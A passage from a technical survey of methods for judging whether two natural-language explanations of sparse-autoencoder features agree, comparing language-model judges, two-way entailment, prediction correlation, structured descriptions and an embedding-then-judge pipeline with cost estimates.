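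A contrast set estimates $m$, the chance that a judge misses a reversal when there is one, but it can't measure how often explainers contradict each other. If $r$ is the share of pairs that are reversals, the judge wrongly accepts reversals in $r \times m$ of all pairs. For example, if 2% of pairs are reversals and the judge misses 40% of them (both figures are invented), it wrongly accepts 8 pairs in 1,000. Since $r$ may be much higher among features related to deception, researchers would need to estimate it from natural pairs of explanations for those features.

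Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that any contrast set can show that a model is wrong about cases near the anchors but can't show that it is right, because nobody can write all the possible edits.

### Encoders trained to pass

Once a contrast set is public, developers can train on it. *PAWS* reports that adding 12,000 of its pairs to BERT's training raised accuracy on its test pairs from 33% to 85%, without any loss on ordinary Quora pairs. At least some of this gain must reflect sensitivity to structure, since a model that only counts words couldn't learn from the same pairs. But the same process generated the training and test pairs, so BERT may also have learned patterns specific to the program that swapped the words.

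Anschütz and colleagues' training made an encoder much more sensitive to negation, but its sensitivity to a changed pronoun ("he" for "she") stayed at 0.01 on the *DEMETR* scale, and its sensitivity to a replaced name fell from 0.12 to 0.04. An encoder trained this way would score very well on the polarity items of a contrast set but might be no better at distinguishing explanations that differ in who deceives whom.

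Reusing a fixed set makes the problem worse over time. *ACES* (2023) describes reusing the same examples in the next year's competition for translation metrics. This lets people compare results across years, but it also gave developers a year to study the examples. Michail and colleagues instead generate new items on demand, which they can do because their edits are automatic. A handwritten set could keep some items private and replace the public ones from time to time.

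The tags for types of difference also let a developer test an encoder on types it was not trained on. If the encoder was trained on reversals of polarity and stance, the fair test uses items that differ in agency and intent, written by people whose work was not in the training data. A gain on those items would be evidence that the encoder had become a better judge of agreement.

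## What could judge agreement instead?

A judge of agreement doesn't have to turn each explanation into a vector. A language model can read both explanations together, or a program can compare the predictions they make about the feature. These methods can in principle catch a reversal, but each has weaknesses of its own:

| Method | What it compares | Cost of each extra pair | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
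| Language-model judge | Whatever its instructions ask about | One call to a large model | Instructions that treat related claims as the same |
| Entailment in both directions | Whether each explanation implies the other | Two passes through a small model | Loose paraphrases and unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Negation-aware encoder | Closeness of vectors | Almost nothing | Changes that its training didn't cover |
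| Predicted activations | The texts on which each explanation says the feature fires | Almost nothing, after one set of predictions per explanation | Texts that can't separate the two explanations |
| Structured descriptions | Corresponding parts | Almost nothing, after one conversion per explanation | Details that the notation leaves out |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on reversed feature explanations, so the evidence for them is indirect.

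### Language-model judges

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used GPT-4.1 mini to score how similar each new explanation was to the feature's Neuronpedia label, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar). The prompt included the instruction "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5."

The prompt also contains five worked examples. "Mentions of dogs and cats" scores 2 against "references to farm animals", and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" scores 4 against "references to music". All five illustrate how close two topics are, and none compares explanations that share a topic but reverse the claim. A judge following these examples could reasonably give 4 to "the assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant", and the rule for unsure cases could raise that to 5.

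The paper reports 81.25% agreement between the judge and people, but this figure includes partial credit for near misses. One annotator compared 100 pairs of explanations against their reference labels and decided which explanation in each pair was better or whether they were equally good. The judge made the same choice in 64 cases and the opposite choice in 3. In the paper's review of 100 explanations with the lowest mark, the judge had wrongly rejected 11% over slight differences. The paper did not review explanations with the highest mark, where any missed reversals would be.

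Agreement with a label can also rank explainers differently from a test against the network. The paper also gave explanations a simulation score (the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100 here):

| Source of the explanation | Judge's score | Simulation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia label (the reference) | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain features | 76.2 | 45.1 |
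| Label of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |

Copying a similar feature's label scores higher than the untrained model when a judge grades the explanations, but lower in simulation. The trained model's explanations often differ from the labels but predict activations at least as well.

*SAEVerbalizer* uses a more lenient judge, called Reference Agreement. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers yes if two explanations are synonymous or overlap strongly, if one is a subset of the other, or if they have "a strong direct logical/contextual association". It should answer no only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". Refusing a dangerous request and granting one are strongly associated, so the judge should count them as agreeing under these rules. A more capable model wouldn't fix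 this, because it would follow the same instructions more reliably.

The leniency is useful because it lets the judge accept "forever" as a match for "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The judge also doesn't accept everything. It counted the best trained explainer as agreeing with the reference on 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5% of features in three test sets, and the same model without training on only 1.2 to 2.5%. But the untrained model's answers were probably easy to reject because most were off topic.

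These percentages also depend on careful filtering of the references, because agreement with unfiltered labels would have meant little. When the researchers inspected 200 random features of one SAE by hand, only 11.5% had both a coherent activation pattern and an accurate Neuronpedia label.

Counting subsets as agreement causes another problem when there are more than two explanations. "Cats" would agree with "animals", and "animals" would agree with "dogs", so in a consensus tool like DECODE, one vague explanation could link two that have little in common. A judge for such a tool should report "broader" or "narrower" as separate answers.

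### Matching points before comparing them

A judge can also work in two steps, so that two explanations don't count as agreeing just because they share a topic. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a text and had them explain why. Each explanation lists several observations about the text, along with whether each one points to a human or an AI, and why.

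To compare two explanations of the same text, they used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge:

1. **Match.** The judge sees the observations but not their direction or the reasons given. It groups observations that make the same point, even if they quote different passages.
2. **Compare.** The judge then sees the directions and reasons for each group, and decides whether both explanations rely on the same property of the text.

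If $G$ is the number of groups and $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the numbers of observations left unmatched in each explanation, the overlap in evidence is

$$F_1 = \frac{2G}{2G + U_A + U_B}$$

For example, with four groups and one unmatched observation on each side, the overlap is $8/10 = 0.8$. A separate score is the share of groups in which both the direction and the reason match.

The two scores can differ a lot. When judging who had the ideas in a text, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the same verdict 98% of the time, and the overlap in evidence was 0.85. But they interpreted only 68% of the shared points in the same way, which a single similarity score would not have shown.

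Two annotators checked the judge's work. Desai and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and is 1 if agreement is perfect:

| Decision | Judge and annotators | The two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do these observations make the same point? | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Do they rest on the same reason? | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

So the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the annotators reviewed groups that the judge had already formed, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. They also covered only 32 and 24 texts, and the explanations they reviewed were of who wrote a text, not of features.

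The method should still transfer fairly easily. The direction of an observation works like polarity, since the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. For feature explanations, the first step could match claims by subject, such as deception in a conversation. The second could check who acts on whom, whether the claim is negated, whether the act is intentional, and any other differences that matter for safety. The two deception explanations would match in the first step but fail the second because they differ on who deceives whom.

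A judge may still get an individual question wrong. Language models often overlooked negation in Yoon and colleagues' tests, so a judge could miss a "not".

### Judges that already know the answer

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied a judge that compares new explanations with published ones. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on attention heads and other components, then explains what each one does. They applied it to six circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) that human researchers had already described. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

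The agent appeared to do well, but the comparison had several flaws. One published description called an attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an explanation that disagreed with this label could have been the better one.

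A judge that knows the published account of a circuit might also fill in what an explanation leaves out. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components and their roles in the best-known circuit, which completes sentences like "John gave a drink to". GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering it. But memory alone doesn't explain the agent's results, because they got much worse when the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the experimental evidence with scrambled data.

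This format can also let wrong explanations pass. The judge has to choose from only two to seven published descriptions for each circuit, so an explanation that reverses the correct description might still be closer to it than to any other option.

Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two attention heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change, which requires neither a judge nor a published answer. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. By this measure, the groups that human researchers had identified were more coherent than random groups in all five circuits tested. The test can show whether two components do the same job, but not whether two explanations of the same component agree.

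### Entailment in both directions

If a natural language inference (NLI) model finds that each of two explanations implies the other, they should make the same claim:

| Pair | Does the first imply the second? | Does the second imply the first? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the assistant deceives the user" / "the user is deceived by the assistant" | Yes | Yes | Same claim |
| "rules the assistant must follow" / "rules the assistant may follow" | Yes | No | The second is broader |
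| "the assistant deceives the user" / "the user deceives the assistant" | No | No | Different claims |

Checking both directions is necessary because a test that flags only contradictions would miss the pair in the last row. An assistant and a user can deceive each other in the same conversation, so the two sentences don't contradict each other, and an accurate NLI model should label them neutral.

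The wording of the input also matters. Most explanations are noun phrases, so they first have to be turned into sentences, either about a text or about the feature. "This text mentions a pet" implies "This text mentions an animal", so sentences about texts are better for detecting that one explanation is broader than the other. "The feature fires on pets and nothing else" is incompatible with "The feature fires on animals and nothing else", so sentences about the feature are better for detecting that the two can't both be exactly right.

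The test's main weakness in principle is that it is too strict. "An AI telling lies to whoever it is talking with" is a good paraphrase of "the assistant deceives the user", but people can deceive without lying, so the implication holds in one direction at best. If explainers write loosely, the test will underestimate agreement. In practice, NLI models may also be unreliable on new kinds of text. The one Frias tried as a repair fell to near chance on held-out edits.

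Negation-aware encoders still compute one vector per explanation, so they don't require reading every pair. They are a reasonable upgrade where polarity is the main concern, but the training that Anschütz and colleagues tried did little for other small changes. This training tends to reduce search quality, but that matters less here because researchers can keep an ordinary encoder for search and use the new one only to compare explanations.

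### Comparing what explanations predict

Two explanations that mean the same thing should lead to the same predictions. One can give a language model each explanation in turn, ask which texts the feature should fire on, and correlate the two sets of answers. This adapts the simulation score to measure agreement by comparing the two sets of predictions with each other instead of with the network's real activations.

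Suppose there are 100 texts and each explanation predicts activity on 10 of them. If $k$ texts are on both lists, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{100k - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{10 \times 90 \times 10 \times 90}} = \frac{k-1}{9}$$

| Texts on both lists | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.11 |

One shared text gives a correlation of 0 because two random lists of 10 would share one text on average. Complete disagreement, where the lists share no texts, gives only −0.11, so the correlation can't distinguish a reversal from an explanation on an unrelated topic. This is acceptable because a judge of agreement should reject both.

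The more two explanations differ in breadth, the lower their correlation. If one explanation predicts 10 texts and the other predicts the same 10 plus 10 more, the correlation is 0.67. A person can also read the texts that only one explanation predicts and decide whether the difference matters.

The choice of texts can determine the result. Suppose the assistant deceives the user in 10 of the 100 texts, and the user never deceives the assistant. If the simulator distinguishes who deceives whom, it predicts no activity from the second deception explanation, and the correlation is undefined because one list of predictions never varies. If the simulator responds only to the topic of deception, it predicts activity on the same 10 texts from both explanations, and the correlation is 1.

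Now suppose there are 10 texts of each kind. An accurate simulator produces two lists with no texts in common, and the correlation is −0.11. If a simulator wrongly marks all 20 texts for both explanations, the correlation is still 1, but the mistake is now easy to find because each list includes texts that plainly don't fit. Random web pages would rarely include either kind of text, so researchers would have to write or search for them. The most useful texts would be pairs of dialogues that differ only in who deceives whom.

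The cost is moderate because each explanation needs simulating only once, rather than once per pair. At Paulo and colleagues' price for having a language model classify 100 texts per explanation, simulating all 49,152 explanations in Kim and colleagues' study would cost about $290.

### Simulators that ignore the explanation

The method fails if the simulator makes its predictions without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that this can happen (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026). They asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a short biography. Some simulators received explanations of how the classifier works, and others received only the task and the class names.

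The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given no explanations or examples scored above 0.7. A simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7, so the same texts apparently misled both the simulators and the classifier. Adding explanations improved scores only slightly for three of the four simulators.

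In a comparison of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" as the opposite of terms like "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", while another associated it with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Both sets of explanations led to the same average score, 0.712. Equal scores don't prove that the predictions were identical, but Poché and colleagues also found that predictions mostly stayed the same when the prompt changed. Someone using those predictions to judge agreement could easily have concluded that the two explanations agreed.

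Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" removes this shortcut but creates another. The best-scoring explanations simply revealed each class's real name. Poché and colleagues recommend including such explanations as a baseline and testing several simulators.

The first shortcut is less of a risk for feature explanations. A simulator can guess a dentist's profession from a biography, but it can't predict what an arbitrary feature responds to without an explanation. Chen's shuffled-explanation control confirmed that two models relied on the explanations they received. A simulator could still use only the explanation's topic. Adding a third explanation that gives just the topic, such as "deception", is a simple way to check. If the simulator makes the same predictions from it as from both longer explanations, it isn't using the information about who deceives whom.

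### Tests with a known function

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew, so they had a correct answer to check explanations against. Some functions do arithmetic or change strings of letters. Others imitate neurons by having a language model, Vicuna-13B, rate how strongly a word is associated with a hidden concept, such as plants and botany. An interpretability agent can try any input and then has to describe the function.

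A "unit test" checks a function's description by giving it to a language model along with three input-output pairs, from which the model must choose the one that fits. For a function that maps countries to capitals, the correct pair might be Germany and Berlin. The other two come from randomly chosen functions of the same type, such as Germany and Europe, or ruby and red. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

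An incomplete description can easily pass the test when the alternatives are random. For example, one of the functions gives the capital of every country outside Asia and nothing for Asian countries. The description "gives a country's capital" would pass unless the correct pair involved an Asian country. Schwettmann and colleagues found that descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss such local details.

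The same design could test a judge of agreement. Researchers could build one artificial neuron that fires when the assistant deceives the user and another that fires when the user deceives the assistant, then use each neuron's explanation as the wrong explanation for the other. They would know which explanations were right and which pairs agreed. A judge would need to pass this test, but passing wouldn't be enough to show that it works on real features, which are messier.

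Output-based tests are closer to real use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature, let the model write, and asked which of three sets of texts matched the description. Only this kind of test can show whether "detects unsafe code" or "makes the model write unsafe code" is the better description, because both may fit the same activating inputs. But two explanations that both lead to the right set of texts may still disagree, especially if the other sets are on different topics.

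When two explanations disagree, researchers can test them against the network. A language model writes texts that fit one explanation but not the other, and the researcher checks which texts activate the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues compared the Dart and HTML explanations in much this way. Testing takes more work than reading the explanations, but it also shows which one is wrong.

### Explanations with fixed parts

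Free text is hard to compare partly because the same thing can be said in many ways. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a small formal language. One kind of element stands for an exact string, another for the forms of a word, and another for a field of related words. Modifiers can restrict an element to particular contexts. In the paper's evaluation, these descriptions were about as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent.

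A program can compare such descriptions part by part. If one explainer writes "the exact string *forever*" and another writes "words related to permanence", the difference in breadth is explicit. But the notation has no separate way to record who acts on whom, so an explainer could write "an assistant deceiving a user" as the name of a field, and the comparison would again depend on free text.

For claims about behaviour, a table with fixed entries might work better:

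| Entry | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | deceives | deceives |
| Who acts | assistant | user |
| Who is affected | user | assistant |
| Negated | no | no |
| On purpose | yes | yes |
| Role in the model | fires on input | fires on input |

Comparing the entries takes no further model calls and always gives the same result. Most of the risk is in the conversion, since a language model that overlooks "not" will fill in the wrong value, though a person can easily see such errors. Many labels would also leave most entries blank; "Obituaries", for example, has no agent. Two blank entries shouldn't count as evidence of agreement.

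### Embeddings first, then a judge

An encoder needs the least compute, so it can pick out pairs that might agree, and a language model or another strong judge can then decide more carefully whether they do. Whether the encoder step is worth including depends on the number of pairs.

If one comparison uses 400 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, judging all 49,152 pairs in Kim and colleagues' study would cost about $20. With so few pairs, there is little reason to use an encoder to exclude any.

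Searching for matches between different features can cost far more. An SAE with 16,384 features and one explanation for each has about 134 million possible pairs, and judging them all would cost roughly $54,000 at the same price per pair. If the encoder selects only the 20 nearest explanations for each feature, at most 327,680 pairs remain, and judging them would cost about $130.

A possible procedure would be:

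1. Embed every explanation, or every clause if explanations contain several claims.
2. Pass on each one's nearest neighbours, with a generous limit.
3. Have a two-step judge decide whether each pair makes the same claim, whether one is broader, or whether they differ.
4. For pairs about deception, harm or similar subjects, compare predictions on texts written to separate the two explanations.
5. Have people read a sample from each outcome, including the pairs that the judge accepted with confidence.

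Reversals tend to have high cosines, so this division of labour sends them to the judge, which can reject them. The procedure must therefore never accept a pair just because its cosine is very high.

Paraphrases with low cosines are the bigger problem, because the first step rejects them before they reach the judge. Testing that step on pairs already known to agree, such as the very differently worded paraphrases in a contrast set, would show how many it wrongly rejects. This would be more informative than reading a random sample of rejected pairs. If a sample of 500 contained no agreeing pair, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or around 800,000 of the 134 million.

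The later steps can also share a weakness. If the same language model writes the explanations, judges them and simulates the feature, it may misread a sarcastic text the same way each time. Using models from different developers reduces this risk, but those models are trained on much of the same text. If all the explainers make the same mistake, only running new texts through the network can expose it.
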